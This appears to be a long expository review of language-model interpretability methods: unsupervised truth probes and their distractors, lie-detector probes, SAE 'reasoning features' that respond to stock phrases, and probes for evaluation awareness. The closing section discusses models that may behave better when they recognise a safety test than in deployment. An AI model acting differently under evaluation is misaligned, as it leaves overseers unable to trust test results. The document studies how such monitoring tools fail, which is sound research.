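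In the last experiment, the researchers added no distractor. They asked whether answers to tricky factual questions were true, using a plain prompt, one with instructions to interpret the questions literally, and one in which a Professor Smith had received those instructions. On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave worse results than the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The wording had a less systematic effect in the smaller models.

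Laurito and colleagues repeated these experiments on Mistral-7B, using a different set of factual claims for the last one. The table gives average accuracy on the correct answer.

| Prompt | CCS | PCA | CCS after clustering | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with a random word | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
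| Factual claims, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Factual claims, literal instructions | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Factual claims, instructions to a professor | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The labelled probe did equally well with all three wordings of the factual task, so the information about truth was still present with the plain prompt, though that prompt made it harder to find without labels.

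The CCS probes predicted the random words with high accuracy, as in the original experiment. But only a few followed Alice's opinion, even though their average accuracy on sentiment was just 0.56. Most followed neither Alice's opinion nor sentiment, which a drop in accuracy on truth could not have shown by itself.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result about Alice and companies, and suspect that their model was too small to represent her bias prominently. Mistral's own answers did follow her, and its accuracy on texts about companies fell from 0.96 to 0.39. PCA, an unsupervised method, still classified all of those texts correctly, so it found the right answer when the model's output was wrong, as the designers of such methods had hoped.

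The clustering column shows a partial remedy. Laurito and colleagues average the two vectors of each pair, sort the pairs into clusters by these averages, and subtract the mean "Yes" and "No" vectors within each cluster. Xu and colleagues similarly subtracted group means to remove the effect of topic, but here an algorithm finds the groups. Clustering helps when the distractor divides the data into clear clusters. It made almost no difference to the factual claims, where there was no distractor to remove.

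### Why CCS behaves like PCA

PCA doesn't use the logic of negation, but it was about 97 to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments, according to an analysis by Emmons that Farquhar and colleagues cite. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. For example, two independent classifiers that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²). Higher agreement is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any two methods may fail on the same hard questions.

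The mathematics gives a better reason. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of a pair's two vectors along some direction. Both average zero after the subtraction step, so the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E(X^2) + E(Y^2) - 2E(XY).$$

Laurito and colleagues point out that the squared terms are large when the vectors lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence, and that the last term adds to the variance when the vectors lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. PCA finds the direction that maximises the whole expression, so it favours much the same directions as CCS. Both methods will therefore favour a distractor that produces large, opposite changes in the two vectors.

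Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which CCS works well. Average accuracies were 87 to 100% with the full loss, 81 to 100% with the confidence term alone, and only 60 to 70% with the consistency term alone. The consistency term, which expresses the special structure of truth, therefore contributed much less than the confidence term, which favours directions of high variance.

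### Is a planted signal stronger than a natural one?

The word "banana" at the end of a film review is easy to notice, and Farquhar and colleagues agree that real data would be unlikely to contain anything like it. Their test was also severe because the activations came from the last token, which was in or next to the added word. A method could fail this test and still work well on ordinary text.

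Planting distractors of different strengths shows that this objection is partly right. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distractor to one solution in each pair at random. When the distractor was a statement in the prompt that a professor had reached the same answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, so a weak distractor can be present in every text and do little harm.

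But some natural distractors are strong enough to mislead the methods. Schouten and Bloem examined COPA, a dataset that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. CCS averaged 59% on it. The researchers ranked directions along which the two texts in a pair had opposite values. The top direction seemed to follow whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes. The researchers chose the label "sentiment" for the top direction by reading the most extreme examples, so the label still needs the kind of test that "truth" failed, but the direction failed to predict the correct answer whatever it represents.

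Canavan and colleagues measured both variables in data that already contained two competing properties. One dataset consists of political statements labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, almost every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions. A distractor that occurs naturally in the data can therefore match a method's answers better than the truth does. The researchers chose this dataset because they expected trouble, so the result doesn't show how common such cases are.

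### Unsupervised elicitation after CCS

Newer methods ask for more than consistency between a statement and its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of true-or-false labels for a whole dataset. It gives each candidate set the score

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I.$$

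The sum is high when the language model can predict each label $y_i$ from the others, and $I$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both being labeled true. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I$. The researchers then use the labels as examples in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them.

ICM reached 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 63.0% for CCS and 92.0% for training on correct labels. On maths solutions the figures were 77.0%, 67.0% and 78.1%. Wen and colleagues say that requiring the labels to predict each other addresses the problem that Farquhar and colleagues had found. This requirement probably excludes arbitrary properties such as an odd number of letters, because a language model couldn't easily infer that rule from examples. But it may not exclude Alice's opinion, because labels that all follow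 her opinion are easy to predict from one another and need not contradict each other.

Other results with ICM support this concern. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used it to predict the opinions of different personas. ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy on one set of survey questions and 81.9% on another, about the same as correct labels (71.2% and 81.0%). A coherent set of labels can therefore describe what a particular group believes. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that methods with stricter consistency requirements would still struggle to separate a model's knowledge from the beliefs of people it can simulate.

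ICM also depends on how prominent a concept is. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The planted property was the target this time, and the method missed it because the model had no basis for connecting it with quality. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a related theoretical conclusion. Such methods succeed when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that produced the data, and coherence alone doesn't guarantee that it does.

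Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM, but they included a method that takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. None of their methods was reliable across all the tests, and clustering the pairs did not noticeably help against the professor's answer. They also found a problem with unbalanced training data. If every claim in the training set is correct, the affirming text is always true and the denying text is always false. Subtracting the averages should then remove the difference in truth along with the difference in the final word, and both CCS and PCA got significantly worse. Surprisingly, they did not get worse when every claim was incorrect, although the same argument applies.

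Labels don't distinguish truth from another variable if the two match throughout the training data, as profession and gender did in the ambiguous biographies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes trained only on tasks that prescribe the true answer. In a deceptive task with two possible answers, the prescribed answer is always the false one, so the probe's AUC for truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. For example, a probe that scores 0.1 on truth scores 0.9 on the prescribed answer.

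Training on data that separates truth from its confounders works much better. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) trained a probe on examples in which truth varied separately from factors such as how likely a statement was and whether it complied with the instructions. On a dataset where truth was negatively correlated with both, the probe had an AUC of 0.976. Across three models and two test conditions, it was the only probe whose AUC never fell below 0.900.

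This remedy needs correct labels and a list of the rivals, so it doesn't apply to the questions Burns and colleagues designed CCS for. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure on such questions could go unnoticed, because nobody would have the answers to check against. A planted distractor can still expose some of these failures, since measuring whether a probe follows the distractor requires only the distractor's values. But a probe that follows none of the planted distractors could still follow a natural one that nobody thought to test for.

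## Reasoning features that respond to stock phrases

A researcher can use a feature's own activations to look for natural distractors that nobody has listed. They find the words on which the feature is most active, add them to texts that lack the labelled concept, and check whether the activation rises. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to features that seemed to represent reasoning.

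Many language models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer a question. To learn what happens inside a model during these steps, researchers have looked for SAE features that are more active on such text than on other text, and have called them reasoning features. But phrases like "wait", "let's break down" and "first, I need to" are also more common in written reasoning, so a feature that detects one of these phrases will be more active on reasoning text too.

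Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and keep the same activation when a paraphrase changes the wording but not the reasoning.

### Choosing the candidates

The researchers sampled 1,000 worked solutions to hard maths problems and 1,000 step-by-step answers to more general questions. For ordinary text, they took 1,000 passages from the Pile. They cut every text to 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest activation in it, and compared the two kinds of text using Cohen's d:

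$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}.$$

The numerator is the difference between the average activations, and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. If activations followed a bell curve, then at a $d$ of 0.8 a randomly chosen reasoning text would have a higher activation than a randomly chosen ordinary text 71% of the time.

The researchers kept the 100 features with the largest d for each configuration, which is a combination of one model, one layer and one reasoning dataset. The main results cover 14 configurations, from two Gemma-3 models and a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The average d of the chosen features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043.

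These candidates are fairly weak. When the researchers ranked the features of one configuration by AUC instead, the best 100 had an average AUC of only 0.667. A typical candidate's activations on reasoning and ordinary text therefore overlapped heavily, so the label "reasoning" would have overstated the evidence even before further tests. The candidates also depended on the dataset. A feature for reasoning in general should be chosen with both the maths solutions and the general answers, but in the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features chosen with the former were also chosen with the latter.

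Some of this may come from the texts. The Pile differs from the reasoning datasets in subject and format as well as in reasoning, so features that track those differences also score higher on Cohen's d. According to the appendix, the texts were truncated to 64 tokens. If the researchers kept the first 64, the sample contains many of the stock phrases that open a solution and little of the checking and backtracking that comes later.

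### Adding a few words to ordinary text

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues ranked the tokens in the reasoning texts by the feature's average activation on them, then inserted a few of the top tokens into 500 ordinary texts using eight methods. Some methods put three tokens at the start of the text, scattered them through it, or replaced random words with them. Others inserted sequences of two or three tokens, or kept a token together with the words that usually precede it.

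The researchers used Cohen's d again to compare the texts with and without the insertions, and classed each feature by the largest of its eight effects. They called an effect large if d was at least 0.8, medium from 0.5, small from 0.2, and negligible below that. The table gives the number of features in each class per 100 candidates.

| Configuration | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
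| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27, maths | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22, maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-trained Llama, general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Average of the 14 main configurations | 44 | 12 | 18 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general | 26 | 17 | 24 | 33 |
| Gemma-2-2B, general | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

The paper's headline result is that 45–90% of candidate features responded to the inserted tokens. This range counts small effects and covers only the 14 main configurations, in which 23–66% of candidates showed a large effect. Including the paper's three older models and two alternative ways of ranking features widens the 45–90% range to 43–96%. In the two Gemma-2 models, only 1–8% of candidates showed a large effect.

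A small effect is weak evidence against a feature's label. With a Cohen's d of 0.2, a text with insertions has a higher activation than one without them only about 56% of the time, assuming activations are normally distributed. A feature could respond this much to "therefore" and still respond mainly to reasoning, especially since the word is itself evidence of reasoning.

Classifying each feature by its strongest effect produces few false positives. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a feature unaffected by the insertions has less than a 1% chance of reaching 0.2 with at least one of the eight methods. But the resulting percentage includes every feature that responds to at least one kind of insertion, even if the other seven have no effect.

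The paper compares the methods in only one configuration, where putting the tokens at the start had the largest effect for 70% of features. A language model processes text from left to right, so words at the start can affect its activations on the whole text. Any three unusual words might therefore have some effect, and the paper doesn't report the effect of inserting tokens unrelated to the feature.

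For a typical Gemma-3-12B feature in the table, inserting a few tokens into ordinary text seems to produce about a third of the increase in activation seen on real reasoning text. The median activation across features was 26 on ordinary text, 69 with the most effective insertion, and 144 on reasoning text. The corresponding averages were 417, 550 and 558, which would suggest that the insertions produce almost the whole increase, but a few features with very large activations dominate these averages.

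### Why an SAE might favour a stock phrase

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect features like these. Suppose that reasoning texts share one stable cue, such as the word "wait", and that everything else about the reasoning varies from text to text. They write the model's activation vector as

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. They give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each direction, and a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total activation. The best code then shrinks the size of every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero.

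The cue keeps an activation of $a - \lambda/2$. The length of the varied part is spread across $k-1$ directions, so a typical coordinate is only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. With enough directions, most of these coordinates fall below the cut-off and become zero.

For example, let $a$ and $b$ both be 1 and let $\lambda$ be 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.2. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.8. If the varied part covers 4 directions, a typical coordinate is 0.5, and the code keeps about half of the varied part's squared length. If it covers 100 directions, a typical coordinate is 0.1, and the code keeps about 1%. In general, the expected share is at most

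$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features.

The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. The vector $g$ averages to zero, so the cue is the only thing that all the reasoning texts have in common. If the model also had a fixed direction for "working through a problem", the same calculation would preserve it as easily as it preserves a cue like "wait", so the argument can't show whether such a direction exists. The argument also leaves out how an SAE learns its dictionary. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, which seems right.

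### Texts written to expose a wrong label

The second stage tested up to 20 features per configuration on which the insertions had a negligible effect. Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro received each feature's highest-ranked tokens and some of its top reasoning texts, with the activation on every token. It proposed a hypothesis about what activates the feature, then tested it by writing five non-reasoning texts that fitted the hypothesis and five paraphrases of the top reasoning texts. The paraphrases were intended to keep the reasoning but change the wording.

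Let $M$ be the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if its activation was above $0.5M$, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation was below $0.05M$. Gemini had up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three false positives and three false negatives. It then classified the feature as genuine or not, based on all the evidence.

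Gemini rejected all 248 features tested in the main configurations as not meeting the criteria, 236 of them with high confidence. It also rejected all 117 features tested in the three older models.

A clear example is feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, whose top texts were solutions to simple arithmetic problems about marbles, cookies and stamps. Gemini described the feature as a detector of the phrase "First, I need to" and wrote texts in which somebody needs to unlock a front door, wipe a table or put on a heavy coat. According to Gemini's summary, the feature was as active on these as on the arithmetic. It was inactive on a paraphrase that kept the calculation, adding the two marbles Olivia found to her seven to get nine, so "reasoning" is a poor label for this feature.

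The example also shows that the first stage can miss a stock phrase. Inserting tokens had a negligible effect on feature 4010, perhaps because the inserted sequences were too short or because the phrase has to come at the start of a sentence. The first stage could therefore underestimate the share of candidates that respond to wording.

Gemini's replacement label isn't quite right either. Gemini's output places the activation on the word "I" within the phrase. The model processes that word before "need to", so the later words can't affect the activation. The researchers did not test the replacement labels on new texts, which is necessary before anyone relies on them.

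Other counterexamples are less convincing. One supposedly non-reasoning text contains a plan for answering a question about sourdough by identifying the biological processes of fermentation and considering the activity of wild yeast. Many readers would call that reasoning. Some paraphrases also change more than the wording. The original marble text describes a plan in the first person, while the paraphrase contains only the calculation. If the feature were labeled "planning aloud", it would be correct for it not to activate on the paraphrase. Gemini wrote the texts and also gave the verdicts, and the paper reports no check by human readers.

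### How often a feature fails

A few counterexamples show that a feature is imperfect, but not how often it errs. The sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues measures how often a feature makes one kind of error, failing to activate on texts that imitate its top examples. A bad label can't lower the score, because the prompt for generating these texts leaves out the feature's label. Tian and colleagues omitted it because early trials with a label produced texts that activated the feature less often.

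Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs with about a million, all trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature, such as one for algebra, can activate instead of a more general feature for mathematics on texts that should activate both. At a given dictionary size, SAEs with more active features per token were more sensitive. The correlation between sensitivity and the automated interpretation score was only 0.24.

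These figures suggest that a reasonably good feature could easily fail the paraphrase half of the search for counterexamples. If a feature misses a random 14% of paraphrases and Gemini writes 50 over ten rounds, there is about a 98% chance that at least three will fail to activate the feature.

But most features failed much sooner, and 75% needed no more than two rounds, according to an appendix. By then Gemini had written at most ten paraphrases, and the feature in this example would have missed three or more of ten only 15% of the time. Each of these features had also activated on at least three of at most ten non-reasoning texts. Errors were therefore common on Gemini's texts, but they may be much rarer on natural text, because Gemini designed its texts to cause them.

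The appendix covers 153 features instead of 248, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. For three of the 153, the search reached its limit of ten rounds, so it may not have found a full set of counterexamples. That would conflict with the main text, which reports systematic false positives and false negatives for every feature.

The result would be much easier to interpret with a positive control, a feature or classifier already known to be sound and put through the same two stages. Neither the main text nor the appendices report one. The Arabic-script feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* could serve, but a classifier trained on labelled examples of reasoning would be a closer comparison. If that classifier also failed, "none of 248" might reflect the difficulty of the test more than the SAE features themselves.

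Measuring sensitivity can't replace paraphrasing. A language model that imitates the top examples of feature 4010 will probably copy "First, I need to", so the feature would fire on nearly every imitation and have high sensitivity even though "reasoning" is the wrong label. Paraphrasing the examples without the phrase tests whether the phrase matters. Doing this for a random sample of reasoning texts, with human readers checking that the reasoning survives, would also give an error rate.

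### Steering as evidence for a label

Earlier studies supported their labels partly by steering, or adding a feature's direction to the model's activations and seeing how the output changes. Ma and colleagues cite results in which steering with reasoning features made the model's reasoning longer. But a feature that detects the word "wait" could have the same effect. Adding its direction may make the model write "wait" more often, and a model that has just written "wait" is likely to go back and check its work.

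Their own steering experiment used the three features with the largest d in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. They added each feature's direction at twice the feature's maximum activation and measured accuracy on AIME (30 competition maths problems) and GPQA (multiple-choice science questions).

| Test | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
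| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

Two of the features greatly reduced GPQA accuracy, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal. Accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that steering often stopped the model from producing a usable answer. On AIME, the differences were between zero and five problems. The researchers tried only one steering strength and did not steer with random directions for comparison, so any large addition to the activations might have done similar damage.

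Even a better steering experiment would give only indirect evidence about a feature's label, because the label describes when the feature is active, while steering tests how its direction affects the output. A feature could accurately detect reasoning without improving the model's reasoning when amplified. Ma and colleagues also say that steering performance is not a reliable sign that a feature encodes reasoning.

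Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a similar gap in GPT-2. The model had to finish sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some SAE features responded strongly to one particular name as the answer. Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for that name, but removing fifteen at once still left the model correct on 98% of prompts. The more selective features tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56). The study tested only a handful of features in one small model, but it shows that a feature can be very selective for a concept and still have little effect on the output.

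Suppressing features can also leave it unclear what they represent, even when the effect is large. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed three features that were very active while a model reasoned. The model then used far less mathematical notation and almost never boxed its final answer, which it normally did. The paper concludes that the features carry both the reasoning and the structure of the output. But suppressing features that tracked only the format of a written solution could have had the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show whether these features carry reasoning as well.

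### Later work on reasoning features

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. A model could still represent reasoning across many features, or in features that combine it with a stock phrase. Ma and colleagues also did not retest the exact features from earlier papers. Their SAE for the DeepSeek-trained model came from Galichin and colleagues, whose 2025 study reported reasoning features but chose them differently, by their activity on a list of reasoning words. None of the 40 features that Ma and colleagues tested from this SAE in the second stage passed.

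Some later researchers have made more cautious claims. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a feature whose top tokens include "think", "remember" and "must", along with common function words. The paper calls the feature's link to reasoning suggestive and does not claim that the feature causes reasoning.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the SAE to address the same problem with backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. The word "wait" is an unreliable sign of backtracking, because a sentence can describe a change of plan without it and a request to wait by the entrance involves no backtracking. An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately. Wang and colleagues instead train one on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens.

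They then removed the typical cue words from texts that contained backtracking. The new SAE still detected backtracking in 66% of cases, compared with under 5% for two SAEs trained on single tokens. The single-token results agree with the findings of Ma and colleagues. However, the new SAE also keeps only about 128 of its 65,536 features active, so sparsity alone doesn't force an SAE to depend on cue words. Averaging may help because the wording changes from token to token while the reasoning continues.

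Wang and colleagues also examined 1,000 randomly chosen features from each SAE. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. This was true of 34.8% of the features in the new SAE and 17.2% in a standard one. Like other readings of top examples, this count doesn't measure how often a feature fails to activate when it should. Even the new SAE missed about a third of the backtracking once the cue words were gone.

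## Evaluation-awareness probes and the format of the prompt

Supervised methods can also learn a surface cue instead of the intended concept. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a chosen property, such as whether a prompt comes from a test. Its label comes from the training examples, so it has a name before anyone checks what activates it. If every test prompt in the training data is a multiple-choice question, researchers will still call the probe a test detector, even though it may only detect the multiple-choice format. Someone who labels an SAE feature from top examples that share both a topic and a format makes much the same mistake. Probes and SAE features both give each text a number, so most controls for one also work for the other.

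### Control tasks and selectivity

A simple probe can predict a word's part of speech very accurately from a language model's activations. The activations may encode parts of speech, or the probe may identify each word and remember its usual tag from the training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real task and with similar frequencies. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere it occurs, for example. The language model can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag.

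This is a control task, and a probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

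The larger network learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Reducing the network to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and made memorising much harder.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which could explain the higher accuracy there.

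A single SAE feature can't memorise labels, because it is trained without them. But a search through thousands of features can still find one that matches the labels by chance, so the result needs a permutation test.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though remembering words is part of knowing a language. They argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain.

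Their alternative compares the full activation vector $R$ with a reduced version $c(R)$ that keeps only the word's identity. If $T$ is the word's tag, the gain from context is

$$G = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the tag that remains, in bits. In English, the uncertainty starts at 3.61 bits. It falls to 0.39 with a fixed vector for each word and to 0.23 with vectors from a multilingual version of BERT, so context adds 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. In six of the eleven languages tested, the estimated gain was zero or slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, so those estimates reflect the difficulty of training probes on limited data.

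This is the counterpart of incremental explained variance, with word identity as the nuisance variable. Unlike a control task, it measures how much information word identity provides about the real tags.

Pimentel and colleagues also show that the amount of information in a representation is of limited use as a measure. BERT almost certainly gives every word in every sentence a different vector, so a perfect probe could recover the whole sentence and anything that follows from it. The useful measure is how easily a probe can extract the property. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this as the number of bits needed to send the correct tags to someone who has only the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. On ELMo's first layer, a probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the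 real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470. The difference is much clearer in bits than in accuracy, and it doesn't depend on finding the right size of probe.

Another objection is that success on a control task does not come from the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A neural-network probe's accuracy fell from 69.6% on GPT-2 to 45.7% on the copy, so it also depended on the activations. They also tested a method that trains a prefix for the model's input instead of a separate classifier. This method ranked worst of three by selectivity, but it would rank best if the methods were judged by how little they learned from the random network.

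### Why a control task misses a nuisance variable

These objections don't address the most important limitation for labels. A control task measures how much a probe can memorise, but a probe that memorises nothing can still pick up a nuisance variable in the data instead of the intended property.

If 500 test prompts all list answers A to D and 500 chat requests do not, a linear probe might classify new prompts with 99% accuracy. For the control, the researcher gives each prompt a random label. The probe can't predict random labels for prompts it has never seen, so its accuracy is about 50% and its selectivity is about 49 points. That is higher than the selectivity of any probe in the table, but the probe may detect only whether a prompt lists answers. Its description length would be equally reassuring, because such a simple rule takes very few bits to describe.

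A probe can also detect a property that the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, but a probe still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the model was trained on mixed tenses. The probe's training and test sentences used different key words, so memorised words don't explain the result. Much of the information came from word vectors the models were given before training. A model could likewise encode that a prompt resembles a benchmark question without treating it as a test.

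### A test detector and its baselines

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, which researchers call deployment. It matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in deployment. Asking a model whether it is being tested can suggest a test, so some researchers look for signs of evaluation awareness in its activations.

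In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe for Llama-3.3-70B from 203 questions, such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated. They paired each question with one answer meaning "test" and another meaning "deployment". The probe's direction is the average difference between the model's activations on the two answers. Both answers followed the same question, so the question's length and format couldn't affect the direction. A new prompt's score is the average projection of its tokens' activations onto this direction.

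They then tested the probe on 400 prompts from an existing dataset that labels each one as testing or deployment, and compared it with three baselines:

| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Random directions | 0.517 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.584 |
| Number of special characters alone | 0.598 |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had found meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than spurious correlations. The last two rows are nuisance-only baselines, which use only the suspected nuisance variable. Neither came close to the probe's score, so a simple rule based on length or special characters can't explain that score. The length-only placebo for Reddit comments was the same kind of test, but in that case length alone reproduced most of the result.

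The comparison with random directions is less informative. Reversing a direction turns an AUC of 0.7 into 0.3, so random directions average close to 0.5 even if many of them separate the prompts well. The spread of their scores would be more useful. The researchers also picked the best of 80 layers using the same 400 prompts, which gives the probe an advantage over random directions tested only at the chosen layer.

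A larger problem is that both nuisance variables are very simple, and neither records whether a prompt lists possible answers or follows a fixed template. The researchers read the prompts with the most extreme scores and noticed that those classified as tests often contained more structured or formatted elements. The probe also misclassified some users' maths questions as tests, including a request to find the three least common values in a list.

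The label affects how people interpret the probe's results. The probe classified 94% of the prompts in one safety dataset as tests. The researchers took this and similar results as a sign that safety tests may look artificial to models. But that dataset contains multiple-choice questions with instructions for formatting the answer, so format could explain the result. Format is a less obvious explanation for the result on another dataset, where the probe classified every transcript of an automated stock trader as a test.

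### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested format directly with a matched design, in which context and format vary separately. Each prompt was either a test item or a user's request, and its format was either that of a benchmark or casual. This gives four groups:

- **Benchmark-style tests** are questions from three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and maths.
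- **Casual tests** are the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.
- **Casual requests** are users' opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.
- **Benchmark-style requests** are ShareGPT messages that a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or word problems.

The standard probe was trained to separate benchmark-style tests from casual requests, the contrast that earlier studies typically used. Context and format are perfectly correlated in those two groups, as gender and profession were in the ambiguous biographies. A second probe was trained on all four groups. Both probes used layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the table shows the share of prompts that each classified as tests.

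| Training data | Benchmark-style tests | Casual tests | Casual requests | Benchmark-style requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The effect of context is the average difference between tests and requests in the same format. For the standard probe, it is $(98.8 - 94.5 + 0.0 - 0.0)/2$, or about 2 percentage points. The effect of format is the average difference between benchmark-style and casual prompts with the same context, which for the same probe is $(98.8 - 0.0 + 94.5 - 0.0)/2$, or about 97 points. For the probe trained on all four groups, the effect of context is about 96 points and the effect of format is about 3.

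Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the original ShareGPT messages. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and sampled the same number of messages from each band, leaving 1,076 prompts in each of the two groups. Length therefore couldn't help the standard probe much during training. The other two groups weren't matched this way. Casual tests were shorter and benchmark-style requests slightly longer, so tests were shorter on average than requests in the combined training data. Length may have helped the second probe a little, but it can't explain how that probe separated the two groups matched on length.

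Rewriting the requests introduced another nuisance variable, which partly hid the effect of format. DeepSeek sometimes filled in the answer to a question, whereas benchmark questions don't include answers. The standard probe classified 55 to 70% of the rewritten requests as tests when these answers were present, and 94 to 95% after Devbunova removed them.

There is strong evidence that the standard probe responds to format. The figure for the same kind of request rose from 0% to 94.5% when the format changed. DeepSeek's wording doesn't explain the rise, because the figure stayed near zero when DeepSeek rewrote the requests in a formal academic tone but left them as free text. The result was also almost identical in every layer reported.

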